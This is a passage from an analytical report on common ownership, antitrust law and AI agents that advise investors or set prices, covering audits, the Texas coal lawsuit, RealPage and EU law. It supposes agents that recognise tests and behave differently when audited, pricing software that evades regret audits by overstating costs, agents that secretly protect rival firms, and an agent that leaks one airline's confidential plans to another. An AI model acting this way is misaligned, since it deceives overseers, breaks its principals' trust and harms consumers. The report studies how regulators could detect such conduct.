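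The map can also change when nobody trades any shares. In January 2026, Vanguard moved the management of its US funds into two subsidiaries with separate investment and stewardship teams, according to its *Illustrative beneficial ownership information*. Mueller, Ising and colleagues (2026), in *New Considerations for Reporting Beneficial Ownership by The Vanguard Group*, report that Vanguard then filed over a thousand amended 13G forms in about a week. The parent company no longer counts as the owner of shares that the subsidiaries manage. If the fund in the example split its stakes equally between two such subsidiaries, κ would fall from 0.5 to 0.33. That fall would be meaningful only if the two teams really decide separately, and the filings don't show whether they do.

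For about a year, companies planning large mergers also had to reveal more about their owners. The US Federal Trade Commission's guidance *2025 HSR Form Updates* (2025) describes what the buyer had to list, including its minority shareholders, any limited partners with a right to choose board members, and certain directors who also served at another company in the target's industry. A federal court struck down the form in February 2026, effective 19 March, but the agencies still accept it from companies that choose to use it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig suggests that companies expecting questions may do this, so the forms that still arrive are unlikely to be a representative sample. The form would have missed most purchases by asset managers anyway, because an investor that buys shares solely for investment and ends up with 10 percent or less doesn't have to file.

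None of these filings names the AI system that advised the shareholder. In the FTC's *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), the agencies asked what it would cost companies to disclose the AI tools they use to prepare merger filings, but didn't ask about tools that investors use to vote.

### Screening markets

With a map of holdings, an authority can calculate κ for each pair of competitors and adjust the HHI concentration index for shared owners. But US merger thresholds are far too sensitive for this purpose. Under the 2023 merger guidelines, the agencies presume harm if a merger adds more than 100 points to the index and leaves it above 1,800.

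The coal lawsuit shows how easily shared ownership would exceed that threshold. Three listed companies produced about 63 percent of South Powder River Basin coal in 2022, and the index stood at around 2,400. The states calculate that merging the three would add more than 2,000 points. A merger is equivalent to setting κ at 1, and the increase is proportional to κ when κ is the same for every pair, so a κ of 0.05 would still add 100 points. Since the average κ for large US companies is almost 0.7 under proportional control, this screen would flag nearly every concentrated market in which listed companies compete.

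An authority could instead rank markets by how strongly shared ownership pushes prices up. In the earlier airline calculation, a κ of 0.5 had the same effect on A's fare as an extra cost of $37.50 per passenger, about 19 percent of a $200 fare. Ederer and Tecu note that economists already use such pricing-pressure measures for mergers involving partial ownership. The ranking would still produce false alarms wherever managers ignore their shareholders' other holdings.

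A second screen would look for concentration among AI providers. The authority could calculate κ twice, first treating each investor separately and then treating all clients of the same provider as one investor. In the earlier example of two funds that each owned 20 percent of a different airline, grouping the clients would raise κ from 0 to 0.5. The difference is the most that shared software could add to κ, and it adds nothing if it serves each client separately.

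The data for this screen are harder to get. Eschenbaum had to match the Australian batteries to their software by hand. For shareholder votes, an authority would want to know how many votes follow the provider's advice in contests close enough for those votes to change the result. It would probably have to demand client lists and records of how often staff override the software.

### Testing what firms did

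Shared owners and high fares can occur together for many reasons, including the way market shares enter the concentration index. A conduct test provides better evidence because it checks whether a firm gave up profit it would have taken if it were acting only in its own interest.

In the first airline example, charging $220 while B charged $200 made sense for A only if κ was at least about 0.27. An authority that saw those fares could therefore infer that κ was at least that high, if its passenger numbers were right and A wasn't making a mistake. The calculation doesn't use shareholdings, so the authority could compare the result with the κ that the shareholdings imply.

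Now suppose both airlines charge $220. If A cut its fare to $200, it would gain $100 a day and B would lose $1,800. A κ of 0.06 would explain why A doesn't cut its fare, but so would A's expectation that B will match the cut, or a secret agreement between them. A conduct test alone can't separate these explanations. The authority would also need to check whether the estimated weight is higher for pairs of airlines with more owners in common, and what happens after an airline cuts a fare. A sharp round of retaliation followed by a return to $220 would point to coordination.

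The estimated weight can mislead when the data contain little information. Eschenbaum restricted it to between 0 and 1, and warns that it can come out as 1 because every value fits about equally well. He therefore counted a weight of 1 as evidence only if including the other owners' profits clearly improved the fit and the range of statistical uncertainty excluded zero. Wrong assumptions about costs can also cause a false alarm, although an authority that can demand internal records is better placed to determine costs than an academic who has to infer them.

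Falling demand is a particularly hard alternative explanation to rule out. The states in the coal lawsuit allege that the listed producers cut output while private ones didn't, and that prices and profits rose. Producers in a shrinking industry would cut output even without coordinating. Falling demand would normally lower prices, but a jump in the price of natural gas, which competes with coal in power generation, could raise coal prices for a while.

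The states compare listed producers with private ones, and coal burned for heat with coal used in steelmaking. These comparisons are useful only if the groups otherwise faced similar conditions. Listed companies might have had more expensive mines, or lenders who were keener to leave the industry. A conduct test would check, for each mine, whether extra coal would have earned enough to cover its own cost and the revenue lost as the price of the company's other coal fell. If not, the company had its own reasons to cut back. If so, the authority would still have to rule out costs that are easy to miss, such as the cost of reopening a closed pit.

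### Matching votes and requests

Matching votes are weak evidence that asset managers are coordinating through their stakes, because most large investors support management on nearly everything. BlackRock and Vanguard have each opposed only about 3 percent of pay plans at S&P 500 companies. Two managers who each opposed 3 percent of plans independently would agree about 94 percent of the time, because 0.97² + 0.03² ≈ 0.942.

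Shared opposition is more informative. Two independent managers would both oppose the same pay plan only 0.09 percent of the time, or less than once in 500 votes. If they both opposed twelve of 500 plans, chance couldn't plausibly explain it, but the plans might all have been terrible, or the managers might have followed the same proxy adviser or applied similar published rules. In the coal case, the states cite votes against directors at several companies that had disclosed too little about climate risk. A manager with a general rule on climate disclosure would cast those votes whatever it thought about the price of coal.

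A more careful analysis would compare proposals of similar quality that received the same advice from ISS, and check whether the managers vote the same way unusually often when a proposal would make a company compete harder against rivals they both own. Index managers are difficult to test this way because they own the rivals of almost every listed company, which leaves few companies for comparison. An authority might have to use companies whose main competitors are private or foreign.

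Requests to management can reveal more than votes, since a shareholder can ask for something specific. Ederer and Tecu mention cases in which common owners used airlines' earnings calls to urge them to cut capacity. An authority can search transcripts of those calls, but private meetings leave much less evidence. Vanguard (2026) names 118 companies that one of its stewardship teams talked to between 12 January and 31 March 2026. The team says it leaves strategy to each company's management and board, but an authority would need notes of the meetings to check that.

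If, within a week, three managers asked four airlines to postpone the same type of aircraft order, before any public news that would explain the requests, that would justify an investigation. The requests would be weaker evidence of coordination if all three managers had used the same language model to prepare, because the model could have suggested the same request to each of them, perhaps in almost the same words. Investigators would need the drafts, and records of any contact between the managers, to tell whether the similarity came from coordination or from the shared model.

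### Swapping the portfolio

An authority could also test the agent directly, as researchers test employers for discrimination by sending identical job applications under different names. It would give the agent the same decision about the same company twice, changing only whether the investor also holds stakes in its rivals. This portfolio-swap audit is a proposal, and the numbers in the example are invented.

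In one version of the test, a fictional fund owns 6 percent of airline A and shares in companies that neither compete with airlines nor buy many tickets. In the other, stakes in A's three rivals replace some of those companies. The instructions, the documents about A and the portfolio's total value stay the same. The fund has to be fictional because an agent told it works for a famous index manager could guess that its client owns the rivals. Each version runs in a fresh session, so the agent can't remember the other.

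The audit should cover several kinds of decision that affect competition, such as a bonus tied to A's profit, an order for more aircraft, entry to a rival's route, and a merger. Suppose the authority runs 500 pairs, each based on a different proposal that would make A compete harder:

| Agent's advice | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Supports the proposal in both versions | 300 |
| Supports it only without the rival stakes | 50 |
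| Supports it only with the rival stakes | 25 |
| Opposes it in both versions | 125 |

The agent supports 70 percent of the proposals without the rival stakes and 65 percent with them. Only the 75 pairs in which its advice changed help show whether this difference is noise. If the rival stakes had no effect, those pairs should split about evenly between gaining and losing the agent's support. A split at least as uneven as 50 to 25 would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time.

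The number of pairs needed is roughly

n ≈ 7.85 × D/d²

where d is the difference the authority wants to detect and D is the share of pairs in which the advice changes in either direction. The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5 percent risk of a false alarm and a 20 percent risk of missing a real difference. With d at 0.05 and D at 0.15, as in the table, the audit needs about 470 pairs. With only 100 pairs, the margin of error would be about 7.5 points either way, so a 5-point difference would prove nothing. An erratic agent requires more pairs. If its two answers in each pair were unrelated, D would be 0.44 and the audit would need about 1,380.

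Running the same proposal 500 times would measure only how the agent handles that proposal. Running 20 separate tests, each with a 5 percent risk of a false alarm, would produce one false alarm on average, so the authority should decide in advance which result counts.

A real difference could also have an innocent cause. A fund with stakes in four airlines is more exposed to a slump in air travel, so its agent might oppose a large aircraft order to limit risk. To check this, the authority could replace the rivals with airlines on another continent, which carry similar risks but don't compete with A. It should also run the audit on an agent explicitly instructed to protect all four airlines. If the audit can't detect the effect in that agent, a negative result for any other agent is weak evidence that the effect is absent.

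Even a reliable negative result would not clear the agent completely. An agent that advises against price wars whatever its client owns would give the same answer in both versions. The audit would also miss a provider that protects its other clients, unless the authority changed those clients' holdings instead of the fund's. A positive result would show that stakes in rivals affect the advice, but the authority would still need evidence that the advice affected a vote and that the vote affected competition.

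Deshpande and Jacobson used a related method when they changed an agent's competitors, but they didn't vary who owned the firms.

### Auditing prices for regret

Computer scientists have developed a different audit for the software that sets prices. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose checking a seller's records for missed opportunities to earn more. They measure these by calibrated regret:

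regret = max over σ of (1/T) Σ [u_t(σ(p_t)) − u_t(p_t)]

Here p_t is the price the seller charged in round t, and u_t gives the profit from any price in that round if everyone else's prices stay the same. The rule σ replaces some prices with others, such as charging $200 whenever the seller charged $220. The regret is the average gain in profit per round, over T rounds, from the best such rule.

If A and B both charge $220 every day, A's regret is the $100 a day it could gain by cutting its fare to $200, so A fails the audit. The auditor doesn't need to find messages between the airlines or show that either would punish a fare cut. An airline that gave up its own profit to protect a rival's would fail for the same reason.

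The auditor has to estimate what would have happened at prices the seller didn't charge. The original method requires the software to charge every possible price with some probability in each round and record the probabilities. But many legitimate sellers never charge certain prices, for instance because they prefer $2.99 to $3.00. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) relaxes this requirement by assuming the highest regret that the seller's data allow. A seller passes if its regret is low even under that assumption.

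A simpler test, in which an auditor checks only whether one fixed price would have earned a seller more over the whole period, isn't enough. In one example, two sellers keep prices above the competitive level for a substantial part of the time, and both pass that test.

A seller can still pass the full audit by acting as if its costs were higher than they are. If A's cost per passenger were $105 instead of $100, charging $220 would earn it exactly as much as charging $200, so A would have no regret. Exaggerating its cost by $5 is enough to hide a $20 fare increase. Hartline and colleagues confirmed the problem in simulations with Q-learning sellers that had reached prices above the competitive level. The sellers failed the audit when the auditor knew their costs fairly precisely, and passed when the auditor accepted a range that extended far above the true cost. A seller can also pass by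 ignoring information that would have led it to lower its prices.

A regret audit would be a poor choice for an agent that votes shares, because votes are rare and their effects are hard to trace. The audit could also miss coordination, since an agent that protects all four airlines may be doing what is most profitable for its client and so would have low regret. Portfolio swaps are better suited to the investors' agents, and regret audits are better suited to the airlines' pricing software.

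### Agents that notice, and records that disappear

Volkswagen's diesel cars detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them than on the road. Hartline and colleagues cite the scandal as a reason to distrust simulated tests of pricing software, which could behave well in the test and then differently when it sets prices for real customers. Their own audit avoids this problem by using records from real sales. The portfolio swap is still vulnerable to it, because a capable agent might notice that the fund is fictional or that the case looks too tidy to be real.

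An authority could make the test harder for the agent to recognise by using proposals from upcoming meetings, copying the format of the manager's files and mixing the test cases into ordinary work. It could then compare the agent's answers with its past advice on similar proposals. If the agent supported tough competition in the audit but had regularly opposed it for real clients with stakes in rivals, the audit result would not be reassuring.

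For that comparison, investigators would need records of the agent's instructions, the documents and holdings it saw, its draft advice, and any changes staff made. A record of the final vote alone doesn't show whether the agent saw the rest of the portfolio. If full records show that it had no information about the client's identity or other holdings, rival stakes can't have directly influenced its advice on that vote.

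The authority could run a portfolio swap on a confidential model because the test needs only the agent's answers. It could use the manager's own system without seeing the model's internal workings. Hartline and colleagues point out that reviewing source code, by contrast, is expensive, can expose trade secrets, and reveals little about how a neural network will behave. A portfolio swap does need the right version of the model, however, and providers regularly replace old ones. Investigators who re-examine a 2026 vote in 2028 may find that the model behind the advice no longer exists.

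## What antitrust law reaches

A shareholder can break US antitrust law on its own if it uses its shares in a way that weakens competition. Companies whose software keeps their prices high usually break the law only if they agreed to keep them high. In both situations the defendant would be a company, because an AI agent isn't a legal person and nobody can sue it.

### When owning shares becomes illegal

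Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914, best known as the law against harmful mergers, also covers small shareholdings. It bars anyone from acquiring any part of a company's shares if buying them, or using them "by the voting or granting of proxies or otherwise", may substantially lessen competition. Because of the word "may", a plaintiff has to show a reasonable probability of harm and needn't wait for prices to rise.

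Section 7 exempts shares bought solely for investment, as long as the investor doesn't use them, or try to use them, to substantially lessen competition. An index fund that buys airline shares because they are in the S&P 500 is probably buying them solely for investment. If it later presses two airlines to stop competing on a route, it loses the exemption, even if neither airline complies. The plaintiff would still have to show that competition was likely to suffer.

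In the leading case, from 1957, the Supreme Court ruled against du Pont, a chemical company that had bought 23 percent of General Motors decades earlier and had used its position to remain one of the carmaker's main suppliers. The Court held that the government can sue whenever the shares threaten competition, however long ago the investor bought them. It also thought the stake was more powerful because the other shares were widely dispersed. Economists who assume proportional control similarly give a fund more influence as the other shareholdings become smaller.

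The Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the Federal Trade Commission and the United States* (2025), a brief supporting the states that sued over coal, gives the fullest official account of which investor conduct antitrust law reaches today. The agencies read the exemption narrowly. If an investor bought its shares solely for investment, a court may not examine the effect of the purchase itself, but it may examine what the investor did with the shares afterwards. An investor can normally talk to directors safely about board size, pay policies and public reporting, but cannot safely push for operational or strategic decisions that make commonly owned rivals compete less hard.

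The safe list includes pay policies, although weak pay incentives cause the harm in Antón and colleagues' theory. The agencies say only that such conduct "typically" raises no concern, so a vote on pay isn't immune, but a plaintiff who challenged one would start at a disadvantage.

The agencies also discuss an investor that urges a company to leave one market for a more profitable one. Output in the first market falls, but the investor's conduct is illegal only if the fall results from harm to competition. The fall might result from such harm if the investor also owned a rival that would benefit from the company's departure.

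They take no position on whether merely holding shares in competing firms can violate Section 7. In 2017 they told the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, that broad limits on common ownership would require compelling evidence of harm, and they repeated this in 2025. The purest form of the unilateral effect is therefore very hard to challenge. If airline A's managers raise fares because they know who owns the airline, and the fund never votes or communicates with them, the fund hasn't used its shares. The plaintiff would have to attack the purchase itself, which the exemption protects.

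The US antitrust agencies' 2023 merger guidelines state that a partial stake can do harm without giving control. They describe three ways this can happen: the owner may influence the company, compete less hard against it, or learn its confidential plans. The second applies when a competitor buys the shares but not when a fund does, because a fund doesn't compete with the company.

Section 8 of the Clayton Act bars the same person from serving as a director or officer of two competing corporations. It makes exceptions for small companies and for companies whose competing sales are small. A plaintiff doesn't have to show any effect on prices, and the antitrust agencies also apply the ban to a firm that places different employees on two rivals' boards. But the ban doesn't apply to a shareholder who only votes for a shared director. As written, it also wouldn't apply to an AI system that advises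 both boards, since the system is neither a director nor an officer.

### The coal case

Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street in November 2024, and an amended complaint in January 2025 brought the number of states to thirteen. The Texas Attorney General's Office accused the three firms of forming a cartel to reduce the supply of coal and raise its price.

The three asset managers all own shares in nine listed coal producers. Together they hold 25 to 34 percent of seven, and about 11 and 8 percent of the other two. BlackRock alone holds 14 to 16 percent of six.

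According to the states, the managers used these shares as part of a climate campaign. In 2020, BlackRock and State Street joined Climate Action 100+, an investor group that presses companies to cut emissions. In 2021, all three managers joined the Net Zero Asset Managers Initiative, whose members committed to vote and talk to companies in line with reaching net zero emissions by 2050. BlackRock and State Street then voted against directors at several of the producers, citing poor climate disclosure, and Vanguard held talks with at least four of them. The states argue that a coal company can realistically cut its emissions only by mining less coal.

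The states compare 2019 with 2022. In the South Powder River Basin, the price of coal rose by 21.2 percent, while the listed producers' output fell by 18.2 percent and private producers' output rose by 6.1 percent. For thermal coal, which power stations burn, the price rose by 25.5 percent and the listed producers' output fell by 19.2 percent.

On 1 August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Texas dismissed three consumer-protection claims under Louisiana and Nebraska law and let all the others proceed (*Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss*, 2025). As far as he knew, no court had previously addressed whether common ownership can ever violate Section 7. He concluded that the statute's wording does not rule out such a violation.

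The managers argued that the exemption clearly protects passive minority investors, but accepted at the hearing that an institutional investor could lose that protection by using its shares. They argued that "using" should cover only drastic steps, such as demanding board seats. Kernodle rejected this because the statute covers use "by voting or otherwise". He took using shares to mean purposely employing them, and thought the alleged votes and private talks qualified. He also rejected the concern that the case threatened index funds, because the states were challenging what the managers did with their shares, not common ownership itself.

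Before the ruling, *Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, noted the states' claim that each manager could lessen competition "alone and in isolation". It argued that holding an investor liable solely for owning and voting minority stakes in rivals would be unprecedented. The ruling only partly addresses this objection. When Kernodle assessed the managers' influence, he added their stakes together and noted that the total exceeded du Pont's 23 percent in seven of the nine companies. That gives little guidance on what one manager with 6 percent could do alone.

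### Did the investors agree with each other?

The states also sued under Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which requires an agreement. Kernodle called this claim "a close call". He found no direct evidence of an agreement, because each manager had made a commitment to the public when it joined a climate group, and not necessarily to the other two managers.

Kernodle did find enough circumstantial evidence. BlackRock and Vanguard joined the net-zero group on the same day, and State Street joined a few weeks later. Similar conduct isn't enough on its own, so courts look for "plus factors", additional facts that make independent action less likely. He identified three: the managers shared a moral motive to fight climate change, they had billions of dollars in coal companies whose profits rose, and they had allegedly agreed to press those companies to disclose their future output.

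A plaintiff would usually have a weaker case than this against an AI agent that votes to protect a portfolio. The agent would not have signed a public pledge or shared a moral cause with other agents. It would still have an economic motive, but so does every investor who owns several rivals.

Competitors who agree to cut output break the law, whatever the effect. Kernodle declined to apply that rule because the alleged agreement was among investors who pressured companies in another industry, and courts had no experience with such agreements. He instead applied the rule of reason, which requires the states to prove that the agreement harmed competition or was likely to do so.

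In a separate claim, the states say the managers pressed coal companies to publish targets and estimates for the emissions their customers would cause by burning the coal, figures that rivals could use to work out how much each company planned to mine. Kernodle let this claim proceed too. Exchanging information about future output can violate Section 1, and here the companies would have exchanged it by publishing these figures.

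### What the ruling leaves open

In ruling on the motion to dismiss, Kernodle had to assume that the states' allegations were true and decide only whether they made a plausible case. He wrote that the states may ultimately fail to prove it. Columbia Law School's *Climate Skeptics Rush to Misuse Texas v. BlackRock* (2025) stresses that the court has not yet taken up the economic questions.

The managers and the states disagree about which year to start measuring the producers' output from. The managers want to begin in 2020, when lockdowns had reduced demand for energy, and output rises from that year. The states prefer 2019 because it was the last normal year. The Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice argue that an agreement is harmful even when output rises, if output would have risen further without it. That is the right comparison, but nobody can observe what output would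 have been without the agreement.

BlackRock's main defence is that coal-fired power stations have needed less coal for years, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*. Kernodle replied that a long decline in demand doesn't explain why prices jumped in 2022, or why the listed producers didn't mine more when that happened. This is a fair answer at such an early stage, but it doesn't rule out other explanations, such as expensive gas combined with the cost of reopening closed pits.

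Both remaining defendants deny the claims. BlackRock calls the theory "absurd" and State Street calls it "new and dangerous", according to ThinkAdvisor's *BlackRock, State Street, Vanguard Must Face Antitrust Suit* (2025).

### Vanguard settles

Vanguard settled in February 2026. It denied any unlawful act but agreed to pay $29.5 million, according to the Missouri Attorney General's Office's *Settlement Agreement* (2026), and accepted five-year "passivity commitments" covering its US funds' investments in US companies. According to Kelley Drye's *Vanguard Settles 13-State ESG Antitrust Suit*, these bar Vanguard from, among other things, using its shares to direct companies' business strategies, threatening to sell shares to influence a company, nominating directors or submitting shareholder proposals. Vanguard must also supply documents and witnesses for the states' continuing case against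 the other two defendants.

Under other terms, summarised in the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc*, Vanguard will not ask any company to take a particular step to reduce carbon emissions, and it will leave the Principles for Responsible Investment, an international network of investors. By June 2027, it must also offer a say in how it votes to investors in funds that hold at least half of its US share-fund assets.

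Today's General Counsel's *Vanguard Settlement in Coal Suit Reframes Investment Stewardship Debate* argues that the passivity commitments largely restate duties that asset managers already had, and that the biggest concession is leaving the climate groups. The most interesting term for common ownership is that Vanguard must vote and talk to companies solely to seek the best long-term returns for each fund's investors. An AI agent that took this instruction literally could oppose a pay plan that would start a fare war, as in the earlier example. The ban on directing business strategies limits what Vanguard can ask of management, but Vanguard still has to vote on pay plans and directors.

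### Where the case stands

BlackRock and State Street have continued to fight the case, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Vanguard Settles on ESG* (2026) noted in April. In March 2026 they asked the judge to remove the claims based on what people paid for electricity. Federal law generally lets only direct buyers recover damages for an antitrust violation, and households don't buy coal. The states opposed the request in April. The managers replied that the path from their investments to electricity bills "stretches through multiple intervening markets and countless nonparties", Law360 reported in May. The claims about coal itself would continue even if the judge granted the request.

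An antitrust claim can fail because the link between the alleged conspiracy and higher prices is too indirect. In September 2026 a court dismissed Michigan's claim that oil companies had colluded to delay the move to clean energy. *Court Nixes Michigan's Novel Antitrust Case Targeting Big Oil* (Drugmand, 2026) reports that the court wasn't convinced the alleged conspiracy had directly caused customers to overpay. The case didn't involve common ownership, but a plaintiff who blames a fund's votes for higher air fares would have to show at least as many steps between the votes and the fares.

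The Texas attorney general election could also change the coal case. Ken Paxton, the Republican attorney general, has led the case from the start, but the Democrat Nathan Johnson won the November 2026 election for that office (Law360, *Democrat Nathan Johnson Wins Race For Texas AG*). If Texas withdrew, the other twelve states could continue the case.

Federal regulators are still warning investors about acting together. In October 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published a report on a successful campaign to elect environmentally minded directors at ExxonMobil. According to Law360's *SEC Says Climate-Tied Investor Actions May Pose Legal Risk*, the SEC cautions asset managers in the report that working together to influence companies could bring more scrutiny.

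### Software and the missing agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies that unreasonably restrain trade. If two airlines' pricing agents each learn that undercutting is unprofitable, and fares settle at $220, this tacit coordination doesn't violate Section 1 because nobody has agreed to anything.

Lawyers also use the term "tacit agreement" for something different, an unspoken understanding between companies that courts treat like any other agreement. Prices can look the same with or without such an agreement, so a plaintiff who lacks direct evidence of one must show plus factors. Besides the three in the coal ruling, courts have considered whether the companies had opportunities to conspire, signalled to one another, gave false explanations for their actions, or did things that would have been against their own interests unless others did the same.

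A conduct test can help with the last of these, but it can't distinguish tacit coordination from a secret agreement. A court that relied on it alone might mistake lawful behaviour for an agreement, or the reverse.

The Federal Trade Commission has a somewhat wider power under Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair methods of competition and doesn't always require an agreement. The commission has used it against companies that invited rivals to collude and got no reply. In the 1980s the commission tried to stop petrol-additive makers from using pricing practices that each had adopted independently, but an appeals court overruled it for lack of evidence of collusion or other oppressive conduct.

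### How a provider can supply the agreement

In a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, companies conspire through an intermediary without talking to each other. The intermediary, or hub, deals separately with each company, and the companies become liable if they knowingly join a common plan.

The Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice describe the classic example, the Supreme Court's 1939 decision in *Interstate Circuit*. A manager of two cinema companies wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to restrict later showings of certain films and telling each that the others had received the same letter. The distributors imposed the restrictions. The Court held that competitors conspire if they accept an invitation to join a plan they know calls for joint action, even if they made no agreement beforehand.

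Later courts went further. In *Masonite* (1942), each company negotiated only with the building-materials firm Masonite and wanted its contract whatever the others did. The companies were still liable because they came to understand that their contracts were part of a larger arrangement. In *Foley* (1979), a man told competitors at a dinner that he was raising his price and didn't care what they did. The others gave the impression that they would follow, and an appeals court upheld the criminal convictions.

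A software company could easily take the role of the cinema manager. Suppose it tells four airlines that its product will end fare wars if they all use it, and all four sign up. Each airline has then accepted an invitation to a joint plan, even though its only contract is with the software company. If the company instead sells the product by promising better forecasts, and secretly designs it to protect all of its clients, the airlines haven't knowingly joined a plan.

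RealPage, whose rent-setting software Calder-Wang and Kim studied, has been the main test in the courts. Renters sued the company and many large landlords. In December 2023 a federal judge in Nashville let their main claim proceed because they alleged that each landlord had supplied confidential data knowing that its competitors would do the same and that RealPage would use the data to recommend rents. The judge applied the rule of reason, as Kernodle later did in the coal case. By October 2025, 26 companies had agreed to pay more than $141 million to settle the renters' claims.

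The Justice Department sued RealPage in August 2024 and announced a proposed settlement in November 2025. Under its terms, RealPage's software may not use competitors' confidential data when it recommends a rent. RealPage may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old, and the models may not estimate the effects of location more narrowly than by state. RealPage must also remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, and accept a court-appointed monitor. RealPage paid no fine and admitted no wrongdoing.

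Most of these settlement terms concern data. Only the term on aligning prices comes close to covering the joint-profit behaviour Eschenbaum found among Australian batteries, where the relevant data were mostly public. The settlement also doesn't bind providers other than RealPage.

Las Vegas hotel guests lost a similar case against several hotels that used pricing software from a company called Cendyn. The hotels were free to reject the software's recommendations, and the guests didn't claim that it shared one hotel's confidential data with another. In August 2025 a federal appeals court held that competitors who separately license the same software don't restrain trade merely by doing so. The two disputes suggest that courts care more about pooled confidential data, or a commitment to follow the recommendations, than about a shared supplier.

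### California and New York

Two states have made such cases easier to bring. California's Assembly Bill 325, which took effect on 1 January 2026, applies to a "common pricing algorithm", meaning any method that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data to recommend or influence a price or commercial term. It prohibits using or distributing one as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, which was already illegal. It also prohibits anyone who uses or distributes one from coercing another person to adopt its recommendation, and a coercion claim doesn't require proof of a conspiracy.

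The law doesn't define coercion. In Harrington and Ortner's model, the provider drops clients for ignoring its recommendations, and a California court could plausibly call that coercion.

California also lowered the pleading standard for all complaints under its main antitrust law. A plaintiff has to make an agreement plausible, but doesn't have to allege facts that tend to exclude independent action. This helps plaintiffs most when the evidence is circumstantial, as it usually is with software.

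New York's law, which took effect on 15 December 2025, covers software that collects rents or similar data from two or more landlords, analyses them and recommends what to charge. It applies only to rented homes and makes no exception for public data. The law treats a landlord who knowingly or recklessly sets rents on such recommendations as having agreed not to compete, so a plaintiff does not have to prove an agreement. RealPage challenged the law in federal court in November 2025, arguing that it violates the right to free speech.

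Neither California's law nor New York's would do much about investors' agents. A recommendation to vote against a pay plan is not a price and probably isn't a commercial term. Only California's law could apply to the airlines' own pricing software.

### European law

Article 101 of the EU treaty bans agreements that restrict competition and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. Concerted practices can include some contacts that stop short of an agreement. The ban doesn't cover companies that merely adapt to what they see their rivals doing, so it probably wouldn't cover pricing agents that learn to coordinate from public prices.

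European law is stricter once competitors have been in contact. It presumes that a company that receives a competitor's plans and stays in the market takes them into account. In the *Eturas* case of 2016, the operator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system sent travel agencies a message announcing a cap on online discounts, and changed the software to apply it. The EU's highest court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have colluded unless they distanced themselves, for example by objecting publicly or reporting it to the authorities. It also held that sending the message didn't by itself prove that an agency had read it.

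Article 102 bans the abuse of a dominant position. Several companies can hold such a position together if links between them lead them to act as one. But an authority must also prove an abuse, and it would have difficulty showing that high prices resulting from tacit coordination are one.

European merger law covers fewer shareholdings than Section 7 does. It applies only when someone gains lasting control of a company, so an index fund's 6 percent stake is not reviewed. The European Commission can still consider common ownership when companies with shared shareholders merge. In its 2017 decision on the merger of the chemical companies Dow and DuPont, it observed that the major pesticide makers had many large shareholders in common, and reasoned that ordinary market shares understated how concentrated the industry was. The Commission approved the merger after DuPont agreed to sell much of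 its pesticide business. It treated common ownership as part of the background and placed no limits on the shareholders.

Article 101 can apply to the way a company uses a minority stake. In June 2025 the Commission fined the food-delivery companies Delivery Hero and Glovo €329 million for agreeing not to hire each other's staff, exchanging sensitive information and dividing up national markets. Delivery Hero owned a minority stake in Glovo for much of that time, and the Commission said the stake had made the collusion easier. Unlike an asset manager, however, Delivery Hero was itself a competitor of Glovo.

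### Four cases with AI agents

If one asset manager's agent voted at four rival airlines against chief executives who wanted to cut fares, a plaintiff could sue under Section 7 without proving that the manager had an agreement with anyone. The plaintiff would have to prove that the manager's shares gave it real influence, that its votes were likely to lessen competition substantially on particular routes, and that the manager lost the investment exemption by casting them.

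A 6 percent stake makes influence hard to prove. Purpose may be even harder to prove, since Kernodle interpreted "using" shares as purposely employing them. A manager that told its agent to maximise returns, without checking how it did so, could argue that its only purpose was investment. It is unclear whether a court would treat the agent's reasoning as the manager's. The plaintiff would have a good argument if the agent's records showed that it weighed A's gains against losses at A's rivals, and staff approved the vote after seeing that calculation. Without those records, the vote would look like ordinary stewardship.

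Antitrust law is least likely to apply when two managers' agents settle on the same voting pattern without any contact. Section 1 would require proof of an agreement, and neither matching votes nor a shared interest in higher profits is enough to prove one. That could change if one manager published a policy of opposing fare wars and called on other investors to follow it. A second manager that then gave its agent the same policy might have accepted an invitation to coordinate, as the film distributors did in the 1939 case.

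The plaintiff could drop the claim of agreement and sue each manager under Section 7 for its own votes. But each manager would then have a strong argument that the court should consider only its own stake. Kernodle added three managers' stakes together in a case where the states also alleged joint action.

When both managers use the same provider, the strength of a Section 1 case depends largely on what they know. If the provider tells them that it will vote their shares to protect all the airlines its clients hold stakes in, and both accept, a plaintiff has a reasonable hub-and-spoke case. The plaintiff would have to prove that each manager knew the plan was joint and joined it, and then, under the rule of reason, that the plan was likely to harm competition among the airlines. The managers' use of identical software would not prove either point.

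The gap appears when the provider combines its clients' interests without telling them. The managers have knowingly agreed only to a service contract. The provider owns no shares, so it's hard to see how Section 7 could apply to it. A plaintiff could argue that the service contracts restrain trade because they give one decision-maker two investors' votes. The Federal Trade Commission and U.S. Department of Justice note that an arrangement can count as joint action if it deprives the market of independent centres of decision-making. But the Las Vegas ruling favours a provider whose clients can reject its advice, so the argument would be strongest when the software casts the votes without anyone reviewing them.

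In the last case, an agent learns of airline A's expansion plans in a private meeting and passes them to airline B. The closest rule is Section 1's limit on information exchange. Future plans are the most dangerous kind of information to share, and the coal ruling confirms that these plans can be about output as well as prices. The plaintiff would have to prove that somebody agreed to the exchange, and that it harmed competition or was likely to.

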